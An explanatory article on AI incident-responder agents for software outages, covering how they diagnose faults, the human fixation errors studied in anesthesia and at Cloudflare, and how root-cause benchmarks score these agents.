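# AI incident responders and the risk of confident misdiagnosis during outages

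## What does an AI incident responder do during an outage?

An AI incident responder is a language-model agent that investigates a failing online service and may also repair it. The industry calls it an "AI SRE", after site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed to keep very large services running. The agent reads the data a service produces about itself, names a likely cause and recommends or carries out a remedy, often within minutes. The cause it names is sometimes wrong. A misdiagnosis is confident when it comes with no sign of doubt or with a high confidence score, and the people who receive it are short of time and often short of sleep.

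An incident is any unplanned disruption that needs a response, and an outage is an incident in which users lose a service.

### Alerts, telemetry and symptoms in the wrong place

Most incidents begin with an alert. Engineers write a rule in advance, such as more than two percent of requests failing over five minutes. When that condition is met, a monitoring program opens a ticket and phones the engineer on call. Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's Claude models available, described going from being asleep to running the incident in half a second in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London software conference in 2026. Palcuie added that on a small rota, the phone may ring at 3 a.m. and again at 4:30 for a different database, and the team still meets at nine.

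The engineer then checks telemetry, the data a running system produces about itself. Metrics are measurements over time, such as errors per minute or memory in use, and they show when something went wrong and how badly. Logs record individual events and may contain the exact error message. Traces follow one request through every service it touched.

Traces matter because the alarm often goes off in a different part of the system from the fault. A large service consists of many smaller programs that call one another. If a shop's database slows down, the payment program waits for the database, the checkout page waits for the payment program, and the engineer gets an alert about the checkout page. In a case Palcuie describes, a request passed among three servers and came back to the outermost layer, where a ten-second limit ran out. That layer returned the error, but the delay was in the backend.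 In a case published by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, the alarm reported server errors. They came from a database that was refusing writes beyond its capacity because of a recent code deployment, but nothing in the alarm indicated the database or the deployment.

Root cause analysis means working back from a symptom to the fault that triggered it. People who review incidents for a living tend to dislike the term because incidents rarely have a single cause, and they prefer to list "contributing factors". Palcuie agrees, and thinks a bad code change is never the only cause because the habits and processes that let it through also contribute.

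Responders often stop the harm before they find the cause. Mitigation means restoring service to users, for example by undoing the last change, adding servers, or steering traffic away from a failing data center. Remediation means repairing the fault itself, which may take days. Undoing a recent change, called a rollback, is quick, and engineers can do it on a suspicion. It also tests that suspicion, because if the errors stop, the change is more likely to have caused them. When rollbacks are easy, Palcuie advises rolling back and checking whether the errors are down.

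Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn in *AI in SRE*, a white paper on Google's practice, that where AI-written code ships very fast, dozens of other changes may have gone out since the suspect one, and returning to the last good version can remove security fixes along with the bug. Mitigation also depends on diagnosis more than the division of labor suggests. An engineer will add servers if they believe the service is short of capacity, or undo a deployment if they believe it broke the service, so a wrong diagnosis can prolong the outage from the first step. A restart may also clear the symptom for reasons nobody understands, which makes a wrong diagnosis look right.

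### The agent's loop

Before agents, engineers did the first pass over an alert by hand. STCLab's two-person reliability team described its experience in an article for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026). The company already had plenty of telemetry, but for each alert the team still had to check the program, query the metrics, search the logs, pull traces and try to fit the results together, which took fifteen to twenty minutes.

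An agent follows the same procedure. A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called the harness, lets it call tools (a metrics database, a log search, the code repository) and feeds the results back to it as text. An alert starts a session, and the model receives it along with standing instructions and often a description of how the service fits together. The agent then gathers the configuration, collects knowledge, generates hypotheses and compares them, according to slides that Papapanagiotou (2025) showed at SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers.

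An AI incident responder draws its hypotheses partly from the model's general training and partly from its memory of past local incidents. *The Long Game*, a post from the operating-systems group SIGOPS, describes agents that write their own knowledge base as they resolve incidents. An entry might record that services often fail because of a wrong connection address and that the agent should check the deployment file. When something new breaks, the agent looks for a match among past causes and then has to verify that it applies.

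To test a hypothesis, the model writes a query, and the harness runs it and returns the result. The model then drops the hypothesis, refines it or thinks of another, and the loop repeats. Two features of this loop can lead to errors later. The agent sees only the results of its own queries, so an early hunch affects what evidence it collects next. The model can also hold only a limited amount of text at once. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google keeps each step as short as possible because a model may otherwise lose track or start making things up over a long investigation.

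The loop ends in a written diagnosis, an action, or a handover to a person. Google's most independent agent, AI Operator, waits for a set period after acting. If the alert clears, the agent stops; if not, it investigates again and forms a new plan. If it cannot find a cause, it escalates to an engineer and posts its whole investigation so far. A cleared alert is a fair test of whether the mitigation worked, but a much weaker test of whether the diagnosis was correct.

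The obvious attraction of AI incident responders is speed. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* describes an incident in which the company's assistant found the cause in 8 minutes and the on-call engineer took 28. This is a single case from a firm that sells the assistant, and most of the human time was spent establishing whether the team's own deployment was to blame. Google has better evidence because it has enough incidents to run controlled comparisons. When engineers received a machine-written hypothesis with suggested checks, the average time to mitigate an incident fell by 10 percent, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. They credit a broader tool, which assembles the relevant graphs and runs automatic checks, with a cut of roughly 44 percent on the incidents it supports. Both figures are Google's own, and neither shows what share of the hypotheses were wrong or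 how much time was lost to the wrong ones.

### Reading, proposing, acting

Companies give these agents very different amounts of power. The most restricted, such as Google's AI Alert, can read data but cannot change anything. AI Alert intercepts an alert before a person sees it, spends about two minutes querying many sources in parallel, and adds its findings to the alert with links to the underlying data. Other agents guide a person who does the work. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, an Amazon study of 232 incidents over 17 weeks, a bot led operators through written procedures, called runbooks, and then suggested edits where it found gaps.

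Other agents propose a repair and wait for approval. AWS says that its Ops Agent specifies the exact operation, the resource it would affect and the steps to reverse it, and that nothing runs until a person approves. AWS also describes a workflow in which one agent sends its mitigation plan to a coding agent, which writes the fix and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a developer must accept before it goes live. LaunchDarkly, a software company, built a chain of three agents to handle its own alerts. One writes a plan and another reviews it, and the on-call engineer first gets involved when a finished pull request is assigned to them.

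Some agents make repairs without human help. Google lets AI Operator do this for minor incidents but requires a human to accept its suggestion for critical operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues place these arrangements on a scale from L0 to L4. At L0, people do everything after the alarm. At L1, the agent investigates, and a human approves and executes the repair. At L2, the agent executes the repair once a human has approved it. At L3, the agent acts alone, but only in scenarios engineers have defined beforehand. At L4, the system handles the whole incident, including the second and third attempts.

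An agent's level of autonomy can change during an incident. At Google, a separate control program stands between the agent and the live systems. It does a dry run of each action, confirms that an incident is open and checks for other actions under way. When the risk looks high, it refers the agent's request to act independently to a human. Engineers can also pause every agent at once with a "red button". These controls limit the damage an action can do, but they don't test whether the diagnosis behind it is correct.

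Microsoft's *Run modes*, the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, separates permissions, which determine whether the agent can access a resource, from run modes ("review" and "autonomous"), which determine whether it must ask for approval before acting. In documentation from July 2025, Microsoft still told customers that the agent needed their approval for any action it took on their behalf.

Read-only agents can still cause harm. They cannot break a service directly, but a person with the access to do so may act on their diagnosis.

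### An alarm at 2:33 a.m.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) is the fullest public account of such an agent at work, and it is unusually specific. It was written for the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. The team runs the system that sends each user's chat request to one of many language models and returns the response. Its triage agent is the same command-line program that Kiro's customers can buy, so the post is also advertising.

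At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because one of the models had become less available. Responses were stalling halfway. Monitoring opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program that watches the ticket queue started an agent session. The agent posted a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. In Somarouthu's timeline, the stages are orient, measure, classify, rule out and publish. Each claim on the ticket links to the query that produced it. The on-call engineer read the brief and only had to type one sentence.

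The brief concluded that streams were stalling silently, that customers were affected, and that the cause was either a bug in production or the scaling of capacity. Somarouthu reasonably calls this "defensible", since the agent had narrowed the cause to two candidates and left a person to choose between filing an escalation and addressing the bug. Somarouthu adds that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but it could only have ruled out those it had thought of. The diagnosis arrived in 13 minutes 35 seconds, though that figure doesn't measure how good it was.

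Several design choices lie behind the speed:

- The agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts. Of all its tool calls, 96.9 percent are reads, and the team can put controls on the rest.
- It has a library of 107 playbooks, each written for one situation. The model carries only the index and opens a playbook when a ticket matches. Loading everything at once stopped working at about the tenth, Somarouthu reports, because instructions for alarms that had not fired crowded out the one that had.
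- The strongest available model leads the investigation, and cheaper ones do the legwork. When a judgment call is truly ambiguous, the system puts it to a panel of models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence.

The same post describes a second case, from a week earlier, in which an alarm on another model had looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched every error to the record of where that request had gone and found that 96.5 percent of the errors came from just two of the service's isolated sections, while the others had none. This ruled out a general shortage and led to a hidden bug in an upstream system. Somarouthu concedes that an engineer could have done the same analysis, but says that would have been unlikely in the middle of an incident on a weekend night.

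When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and inserts it into every later session. The team admits that the pipeline that captured these lessons at one point accepted whatever text was pending. A bad lesson stored this way would go into every later investigation. The agent handles about 250 investigations a month and has begun to draft repairs. A human must review each repair, and only a human may resolve a ticket.

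Somarouthu says that engineers now review a finished investigation at 2:46 instead of starting one at 2:33. This is a relief for the on-call engineer, but it also means that their first account of the incident comes from the agent.

### Twenty-two images on New Year's Eve

The AI's first assessment is sometimes better than the engineer's would have been. On December 31, when few staff were working, internal server errors began to climb on Claude Opus 4.5. Palcuie opened Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked it to investigate. He had already written a file for it describing how a request travels from the edge of the network to the chips that run the model, and it also had a company-wide file listing where to find the data.

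Claude queried the last hour of errors and within seconds found an unhandled exception in the image-processing code. It located the relevant spot in the codebase and found a possible explanation. But the code had been live for weeks, and nobody had hit the bug until that night, so Claude read some of the failing requests. Each contained exactly 22 images, the number that triggered the fault. Another query found about 200 accounts sending exactly 22 images, all starting at roughly the same time. Claude then checked when those accounts had signed up and found about 4,000 accounts from the same window, created at nine a minute with the same email template and provider. About 3,800 of them had existed since December 28 without ever sending a request.

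Claude concluded that this was fraud and said to stop looking at the server errors. Palcuie says he would otherwise have looked only at the errors, filed a bug for the team that owned the code, and never woken the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve.

Palcuie picked the story himself and shortened it for the stage, and he works for the company that makes the model. Still, it is a convincing success, mainly because each step produced a count that a person could check. The bug was real, so a diagnosis that stopped there would have been true but incomplete. Claude got further because it kept investigating why the bug had appeared that night. Its verdict was unhedged and correct. In the same talk, Palcuie describes a type of outage that Claude repeatedly misdiagnoses as a lack of capacity. He rates it as superhuman at gathering signals and far less reliable at working out what they mean.

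### Who offers and uses these agents

By the end of 2026, most large vendors in the field were selling an AI incident responder. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) reported in April that Amazon's agent, in preview since late 2025, had become generally available. The release added support for systems on Microsoft's cloud and on customers' own premises, and the agent is now called the Ops Agent. Microsoft's agent went on general sale in March. Cognition launched an on-call version of its coding agent, Devin, in October. In November, Kelly (2026), in *‘This is a massive change’*, reported that PagerDuty, whose software does much of the industry's paging, had presented an agent named Paige. Honeycomb (2026), a telemetry company, announced agents that act only within set limits and made them generally available on December 1,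 with a link from every finding to its source. A day later, Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, described a product from the start-up NeuBird in which the agent acts as incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgment. (The outlet's video studio is a paid media partner of the conference where NeuBird launched the product.) A company may not need to buy anything, because according to CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026), the coding agents that engineers already use can investigate incidents too.

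Most usage figures come from the companies that sell these agents. Jain (2026), in *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*, reports more than 1,300 agents on Microsoft's own services and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, say that Cognition's agent handles thousands of alerts a day and that it handled half of all incidents from start to finish at AngelList, an investment platform.

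Survey results are more mixed. For *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering 2026*, the monitoring company Dynatrace surveyed 919 senior IT staff at enterprises with revenues of at least $500 million. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that half use AI-powered tools for automated incident response, but that category includes much more than agents. In the SRE Report 2026, published by LogicMonitor, only 18 percent of respondents said that their organization had deployed language-model agents or other agentic AI for any purpose, and another 38 percent planned to within a year. In the same survey, 60 percent of directors thought that AI had reduced repetitive manual work, compared with 38 percent of the people who do that work.

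People are less willing to let the agent act than to let it investigate. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* reports that respondents to the company's survey overwhelmingly valued help with root cause analysis and worried about AI that acts without oversight. In a PagerDuty survey, 44 percent required a human whenever AI repairs a customer-facing system. Practice also varies. The technology chief of Reducto, a Cognition customer, said in October that its engineers mostly no longer get paged. Earlier in the year, Palcuie said Claude had not taken over Anthropic's on-call rotation, and pointed to his team's job openings as proof.

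## How do human responders get stuck on a wrong diagnosis?

Most research on how people get stuck on a wrong diagnosis comes from operating rooms, cockpits and control rooms, where people also have to identify a fault while it is getting worse. Hochstein (2026), a software researcher who became a reliability engineer, complains in the open letter *Dear researchers* that software engineering has contributed very little. The findings from these other fields should apply reasonably well to outages, because outages are hard in similar ways. Every minute costs money. A failing service rarely stops altogether but gets better and worse from one minute to the next, and no single engineer understands all of it. Healthy services also produce some errors all the time, so an error seen during an outage may be unrelated to it.

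Hochstein's example is an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. A new internal service was sending lists of fifteen to twenty thousand items in a single message, and each item opened a new network connection. The servers ran out of ports, the numbered slots that connections need. That set off a flood of error messages, writing them to disk used up memory, and the operating system killed the program. During the outage, Jim Calabro, a Bluesky engineer, saw heavy packet loss between a cloud provider and the company's data center. The packet loss was real, but he mistook it for the cause and announced on the public status page that a third party was at fault.

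### Fixation errors

A wrong first diagnosis is common, and most responders soon drop it. De Keyser and Woods called the failure to revise one's account of a situation as new evidence comes in a "fixation error", in a 1990 paper on "failures to revise situation assessment in dynamic and risky systems". An engineer who spends twenty minutes on a bad theory because the decisive log has not arrived yet is unlucky, but commits a fixation error by keeping the theory once the log is on the screen.

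Anesthesia researchers distinguish three patterns. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation lists all three in *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (2019), and an anesthetist's column in the magazine CPM (2019) gives them nearly the same names. They are easy to picture in an online shop whose checkout page is failing:

- "This and only this": the responder considers a single diagnosis. An engineer decides that the database is short of capacity and adds a server. Nothing improves, so the engineer adds another.
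- "Everything but this": the responder considers several diagnoses but never the right one. The team checks the database, the network and the latest code deployment. Nobody thinks of a settings file that a program rewrites every few minutes, because nobody regards it as a change.
- "Everything is fine": the responder decides that there is no real problem. Hochstein describes how this could happen in software. A graph of processor use may show an average over many machines, and the average can look normal while one machine is badly overloaded. An engineer who trusts the graph will put the complaints down to background noise.

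France's national health authority (HAS, 2023) says that people fixated on a wrong diagnosis don't notice their fixation, although they may look stubborn to others. Pressure for results, stress, alarms and noise all make fixation worse, and an on-call engineer at 3 a.m. faces most of these. If HAS is right, reminding fixated people to keep an open mind will do little good, because they already believe they have one. A colleague is more likely to notice the problem.

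### How a first explanation shapes the evidence

Sensemaking is the process of building and revising an account of events as they unfold. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, applied the idea to crises in a 1988 paper on the Bhopal chemical disaster. He argued that people come to understand a crisis by acting on it, and that their actions also change the crisis. Suppose an engineer restarts half the servers to see whether that helps. The restart clears those servers' memory and shifts their traffic to the other half, which may then raise alarms too. Some of the new evidence the engineer sees is a result of the restart.

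Weick also thought that people become committed to what they have done. Someone who has acted in public, in a way that is hard to undo, looks for reasons why it was right, and those reasons affect what they notice next. On this view, posting an early theory on a status page is risky, because a team that has told its users a supplier is to blame has a motive to keep reading the evidence that way. Calabro, however, retracted the claim and apologized for it.

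Gary Klein and colleagues described the mechanism more closely in *A Data/Frame Theory of Sensemaking* (2006). A frame is any structure that people use to explain events, such as a story, a map or a familiar script. One or two early facts suggest a frame, which then determines where people look and what they count as data. An engineer who suspects a supplier's network will measure packet loss, while one who suspects the company's own new service will count its open connections. In the Bluesky outage, both would have found something that seemed to support their suspicion.

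When responders find a fact that doesn't fit their diagnosis, they can explain it away, doubt the diagnosis and test it against a rival, or replace it. Explaining the fact away is often correct, since sensors fail and stray errors are common. This makes it hard for responders to notice their own fixation, because each explanation is reasonable on its own and nobody considers how many have accumulated.

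Some evidence suggests that people get stuck less often than the theory might predict. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn watched scientists analyze their own data and found that the scientists paid more attention to anomalies than to expected results and kept returning to them, sometimes for a long time. They would pick out the odd feature, propose an explanation and check it against the display. But these sessions were informal, without the pressure of an emergency. *The impact of the framing effect on performance in a simulated emergency*, a recent randomized trial, tested framing, in which the way someone first presents a case sways later thinking about it. Medical officers received handovers with different framings before a simulated anesthetic emergency, and the framing made no difference to how soon they reached the correct diagnosis. This result counts against the idea that people always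 hold on to a misleading first account, but one small trial cannot settle much, and it did not test anchoring, the habit of giving a first hypothesis too much weight, which language models also have.

### Thirty-nine trainees and a blocked tube

The most detailed study of people getting stuck on a wrong diagnosis took place in a simulated operating room. Jenny Rudolph ran it for her doctoral dissertation, *Into the big muddy and out again*. She and two colleagues then published a mathematical model of the results in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009). An earlier draft of that paper, *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008), gives the study's design and numbers.

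In Rudolph's study, 39 advanced trainees in anesthesia each took over the care of a computer-controlled mannequin in a fully staffed operating room. The mannequin simulated a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall because mucus had partly blocked the breathing tube. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little of the paralyzing drug could also have explained the fall, but some piece of evidence contradicted each of them. A little air still got through the tube, so she declined slowly, and treatment for anything other than the blockage brought no lasting improvement. Rudolph tracked what the trainees said aloud about their diagnoses, tests and treatments, then reviewed the video with them.

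Rudolph sorted the doctors into four groups. The figures in the last three columns are averages.

| Group | Doctors | Solved the problem | Different diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favorite | Different treatment steps per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Wandering | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

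The fixated doctors considered nearly four diagnoses each, but they kept returning to the same favorite and tended to repeat one treatment step instead of moving on to the next. The largest group had the opposite problem, which Morrison and colleagues call "diagnostic vagabonding". These doctors had the most ideas, but they jumped from one to another and tested hardly any of them properly. The usual advice against fixation, to consider more possibilities, would not have helped them. The adaptive doctors had slightly fewer ideas than the vagabonding doctors but followed each one more than twice as far.

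Some of this pattern is built in, because Rudolph grouped the doctors by the same kind of behavior that the table counts. Seven of the nine adaptive doctors solved the problem and none of the other thirty did, which is harder to dismiss, though the study used one scenario with one right answer. Rudolph attributed the failures to limits in reflection, communication and the ability to catch one's own errors while working, rather than to weak technical knowledge.

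The model was meant to explain why similar doctors could reach such different outcomes. A simulated doctor always has a leading diagnosis and a runner-up. The leading diagnosis starts with a plausibility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the doctor works through its tests and treatments, the results support the diagnosis if it is right and count against it if it is wrong. But the surer the doctor becomes, the less weight new results get, which lets the doctor become surer still. The runner-up becomes more plausible for as long as the patient fails to improve, though more slowly when the doctor is confident. If it becomes more plausible than the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and starts at the first step of its treatment.

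Morrison and colleagues set up a case in which the first three diagnoses were wrong and the fourth was right. They then varied a single number that set how strongly confidence reduces the weight of new results. At 1, the doctor became completely certain of the first diagnosis and never abandoned it. At 0.15, the doctor quickly rejected the three wrong diagnoses, but also rejected the right one before the tests had produced enough evidence to support it. At values in between, the doctor held each wrong diagnosis briefly, but long enough to run the tests that ruled it out, and kept the right one after reaching it.

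So even a wrong diagnosis helps early on if it is plausible and the doctor goes on to test it. The doctor can use it to choose the first test, and a little stubbornness keeps the doctor testing until there is an answer. When the modelers varied the time the wandering doctor needed for each step from one minute to sixteen, the faster runs settled on the right diagnosis and the slower ones wandered, with nothing in between. Morrison and colleagues expect wandering when urgency and stakes are high, information is slow to arrive and there are many plausible explanations. These conditions fairly describe a large outage. They also warn that training people out of fixation could make more of them wander.

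The model has limits, some of which its makers admit. Being slow to think of alternatives can cause fixation as easily as overconfidence can, and they had too little data to tell which was responsible. They also assumed that a wrong diagnosis always produces evidence against itself, but during an outage a lucky restart can seem to confirm one.

Acting to test a diagnosis also has to do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. *Behind Human Error*, a monograph that Woods co-wrote, describes a decision that flight director Lunney faced 79 minutes after the explosion on Apollo 13. Controllers wanted to shut a valve on a fuel cell. If they did, two-thirds of the command and service module's power supply would be gone, even if they later found another way to restore the oxygen pressure. Lunney repeatedly asked whether they were sure, and later called this "stalling". The explosion had already closed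 the valve, but nobody in the room could have known that. According to *Behind Human Error*, every responder has to trade off acting early on little information against waiting for more, and either choice can look like a blunder afterward. Software engineers face an easier choice than Lunney did because they can undo most of what they try.

### What engineers do

Engineers often use that freedom. Hochstein says they undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging. *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, a second post on Hochstein's blog, adds that they sometimes change the system just to test a hypothesis. They also accept fixes that they would normally never allow into the code. Bluesky's engineers got their service running by making each connection from a randomly chosen local address, which gave them many more ports. Calabro called the fix "insane",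 but it worked before anyone had found the underlying fault.

The closest study of engineers diagnosing a live failure is Allspaw (2015), a master's thesis titled *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*. Allspaw reconstructed an incident at Etsy, the online marketplace where he worked, on December 4, 2014, during the holiday shopping season. Five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers took part. Allspaw used their chat transcripts, logs of the graphs they opened, the times of their code changes, the alerts that fired, and interviews in which the engineers reviewed these records.

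A blog summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the timeline. Shortly after 1 p.m. Etsy's homepage stopped showing shoppers their personal feed and fell back to a generic list of popular items. At 1:18 someone noticed that a request that filled the page's sidebar had become very slow. At 1:24 the team discussed whether a "featured shop" in the sidebar was to blame. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to requests for one particular shop, which had closed. Four minutes later they discovered that the requests came from another part of the sidebar, which displayed posts from the company's blog, including one that linked to the shop. They took the post down, and by 2:15 the sidebar was back with the blog section switched off. Etsy's system normally stored responses for reuse but did not store error messages, so every visit to the homepage had sent a new request for the closed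 shop.

The featured-shop theory lasted about twelve minutes. It was wrong about the part of the page but right that a single shop was involved, so checking it brought the engineers close to the real cause. They went through five hypotheses in all, and each time someone voiced one, the team looked for data to confirm or refute it, much as Rudolph's adaptive doctors did.

Allspaw identified three rules of thumb for diagnosis. The engineers first looked for a recent software change that matched the symptoms. If they found none, they widened the search to anything they could imagine. To choose among the possibilities, they took the one that came to mind most easily, because it resembled either a past incident that had been hard to diagnose or something that had happened lately. (A fourth rule was about coordination. The engineers relied on colleagues to review their changes more than on automated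 tests, and twice they didn't wait for the tests to finish.)

These habits are sensible for people in a hurry, but each can go wrong. A search for software changes will miss other triggers, such as a shop closing or a blog post going up. The third rule is the riskiest, since a memorable incident comes to mind whether or not it is relevant. Allspaw studied a single incident that ended well, which cannot show how often the rules mislead responders.

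Marisa Grayson studied four more incidents for a 2018 thesis at Ohio State University and summarized the work in *Approaching Overload* (Grayson, 2019). The cases came from a consortium of technology companies and researchers, and the main evidence was the responders' chat logs. Grayson charted each case on a timeline, with the responders' hypotheses at the top, the odd signals they saw in the middle and their interventions at the bottom. A blurred band, the "line of certainty", separates ideas that somebody suggested from ideas that the team acted on. A reader can follow a theory as it appears, gains support and is replaced by another.

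In these cases the responders began with gaps in their understanding of the system and filled them as they went. Faults produced effects far from their source, and simultaneous problems could hide one another. Grayson also treats hypotheses as belonging to the group. A theory typed into the chat gives others a direction to search in, and a colleague with a different view of the system can widen the search. That matters if fixated people cannot see their own fixation. Because a chat log contains only what people chose to type, the chart misses engineers' unspoken doubts and any theories they silently clung to.

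### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, and blocking attacks is a large part of its business. On November 18, 2025, visitors to those sites began to get error pages. The company called it its worst outage since 2019, and its report, Cloudflare (2025), openly describes the mistakes its responders made in diagnosing the problem.

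The trouble began at 11:05 UTC with a change to a database's permissions. Every five minutes, a program queried this database to build a file for the machine-learning model used to distinguish bots from people. After the change, the query returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, which are the traits the model uses, and Cloudflare's traffic-handling software had a fixed limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over this limit, and the software crashed. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, according to Cloudflare's timeline.

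The team first suspected an attack, partly because the whole network failed, recovered and failed again, which Cloudflare says was very unusual for an internal error. This happened because Cloudflare was rolling out the permissions change gradually. Only part of the database had it, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part answered the query. Then, by coincidence, the company's status page went down. The page runs entirely on infrastructure outside Cloudflare's network, so some of the engineers concluded that an attacker was targeting both. People in the incident chat also worried that this was the next in a recent run of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices.

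This is an example of Allspaw's third rule, since the responders drew their explanation from a recent and memorable event. It also shows how a responder's frame affects which data they treat as evidence. A failed status page is strong evidence to someone looking for an attacker but means little to someone looking for a bad file.

The engineers also spent time on the wrong part of the system. From 11:32 to 13:05 they investigated Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on, because its poor responses looked like the first symptom. They tried rerouting traffic and limiting accounts. Workers KV was failing only because its requests passed through the crashing software.

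Several things probably helped change the team's mind, though Cloudflare does not single one out. Once every part of the database had the new permissions, every new file was bad, and the network stopped recovering between failures. Those odd recoveries had made the team suspect an attack. At 13:05 the engineers had Workers KV and a related login service fall back to an earlier version of the traffic software, which the bad file affected less, and the errors dropped. They did this to reduce the harm, but the result also suggested that the fault lay in the traffic software and not in the storage service. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files and saw that an old one restored service. By 14:30 a good file had gone out to the whole network and most traffic was flowing, although the last services did not recover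 until 17:06.

Whether this was a fixation error depends on what the engineers could have known, and when. ThousandEyes (2025), an analysis by an outside monitoring firm, notes that the errors indicated a failure inside the servers, not a break in the network. They were visible within minutes and made an attack that simply clogs the connections less likely, but they didn't rule out one that overloads the servers. The permissions change was a better clue. It had gone out 23 minutes before the first errors, and a search for recent changes might have turned it up, but Cloudflare does not report when anyone first linked it to the outage. For the first part of the outage, much of the evidence the team had did favor an attack, so calling their suspicion a fixation relies on hindsight. Still, it delayed the fix. The team became confident of the trigger 129 minutes after the first errors, and the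 main repair took another 53.

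## How often do AI agents name the right cause?

Cloudflare's engineers took more than two hours to become confident of the trigger. An AI incident responder would probably have offered a diagnosis within minutes, but it is hard to say how likely that diagnosis was to be right. Agents running recent models mostly named the right cause between a fifth and three-quarters of the time on the harder public tests of 2026. The best models were nearly always right on tests where someone had prepared the evidence first. Much of that gap comes from how researchers build and score the tests.

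### Incidents with a known answer

Researchers can score a diagnosis only if they already know what caused the incident. They can use a past incident from a company's records or break a working system on purpose. They then give the agent the telemetry, ask what went wrong and compare its answer with the known cause.

OpenRCA is a benchmark of 335 recorded incidents from a telecom system (51), a bank (136) and an online market (148), with 68.5 gigabytes of metrics, logs and traces (Kim, Park and colleagues, *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, 2026). The agent has to name the component that failed, the time the failure began and the reason, such as a memory leak. An answer is perfect only if all three are right, though one that gets only the start time wrong would still help an on-call engineer.

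Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses snapshots of 59 incidents on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines. The agent searches the saved files and lists the objects it holds responsible. In one task, users cannot reach a shop's front end, and the right answer is a single network rule that blocks all its ports. A run scores zero if the agent misses any true cause. Otherwise the score is the share of its listed objects that are true causes, so naming the right rule plus one unrelated object earns 0.5. The share of runs in which agents find every true cause is therefore at least as high as the headline score, and probably higher.

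Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built *SREGym*, a set of 90 problems in which the agent can query running services, watch them change and attempt a repair. They object to snapshots because engineers diagnose partly by probing a system and seeing how it responds. They also object to grading by exact labels because they often saw correct answers fail for using a name that didn't match the label. Their grader is a language model with a checklist of nine yes-or-no questions. These cover whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began, whether it correctly identifies details such as a wrong port number, and whether it overstates or understates the damage. A diagnosis needs seven-ninths of the marks to pass. The grader's verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

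Test builders don't always agree on what counts as the cause. *The hard part of AI root cause analysis is no longer the model* (Sivko, 2026), a post from the monitoring company Coroot, describes a test in which Chaos Mesh, a tool for causing faults on purpose, was slowing the network. Models passed only if they named the Chaos Mesh experiment. On ITBench-AA, by contrast, an agent that adds a Chaos Mesh controller to its list of causes loses marks for a false positive. Either rule is defensible, but an agent tuned to one could do badly under the other.

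### From 4 percent to 58 percent

Kim and colleagues ran five models from 2025 on all of OpenRCA. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a perfect answer for 12.5 percent of incidents, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4, for 3.9 percent. Newer models have superseded all five, so these results don't show the current state of the art.

Even at the time, these results depended on more than diagnostic skill. The tests used the agent published with OpenRCA, in which one language model plans the investigation and another writes Python code to search the data. Claude Sonnet 4 produced faulty code in 65.5 percent of its runs. Across all five models, the agent searched the wrong time window in 23.3 percent of runs, mainly because of a time-zone mismatch with the dataset.

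Scores have risen a lot since. Anthropic reported 34.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, according to LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. In August 2026, Huang, Lyu and colleagues published results for four newer models in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*. GPT-5.5 scored 31.8 percent in OpenRCA's own agent, RCA-Agent, and 44.9 percent in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 46.1 percent in Codex. When the researchers let GPT-5.5 learn from earlier incidents on the same systems, its average rose to 58.0 percent.

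The comparison with Kim and colleagues' results is rough. Huang and colleagues tested only the latest fifth of the incidents, and they gave the three systems equal weight, so about ten telecom incidents account for a third of the score. Still, the rise from 12.5 to 31.8 percent with nearly the same harness is probably too large to be due to sampling chance. The harness and the learned history then each added 13 points.

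GPT-5.5 is no longer new either, and the best public evidence on later models is the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. When the test launched in May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2 percent, followed by Step 5 Preview at 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5. GPT-6 Astra takes the fewest steps per task of any model listed, 12.9 on average, but is not among the top three.

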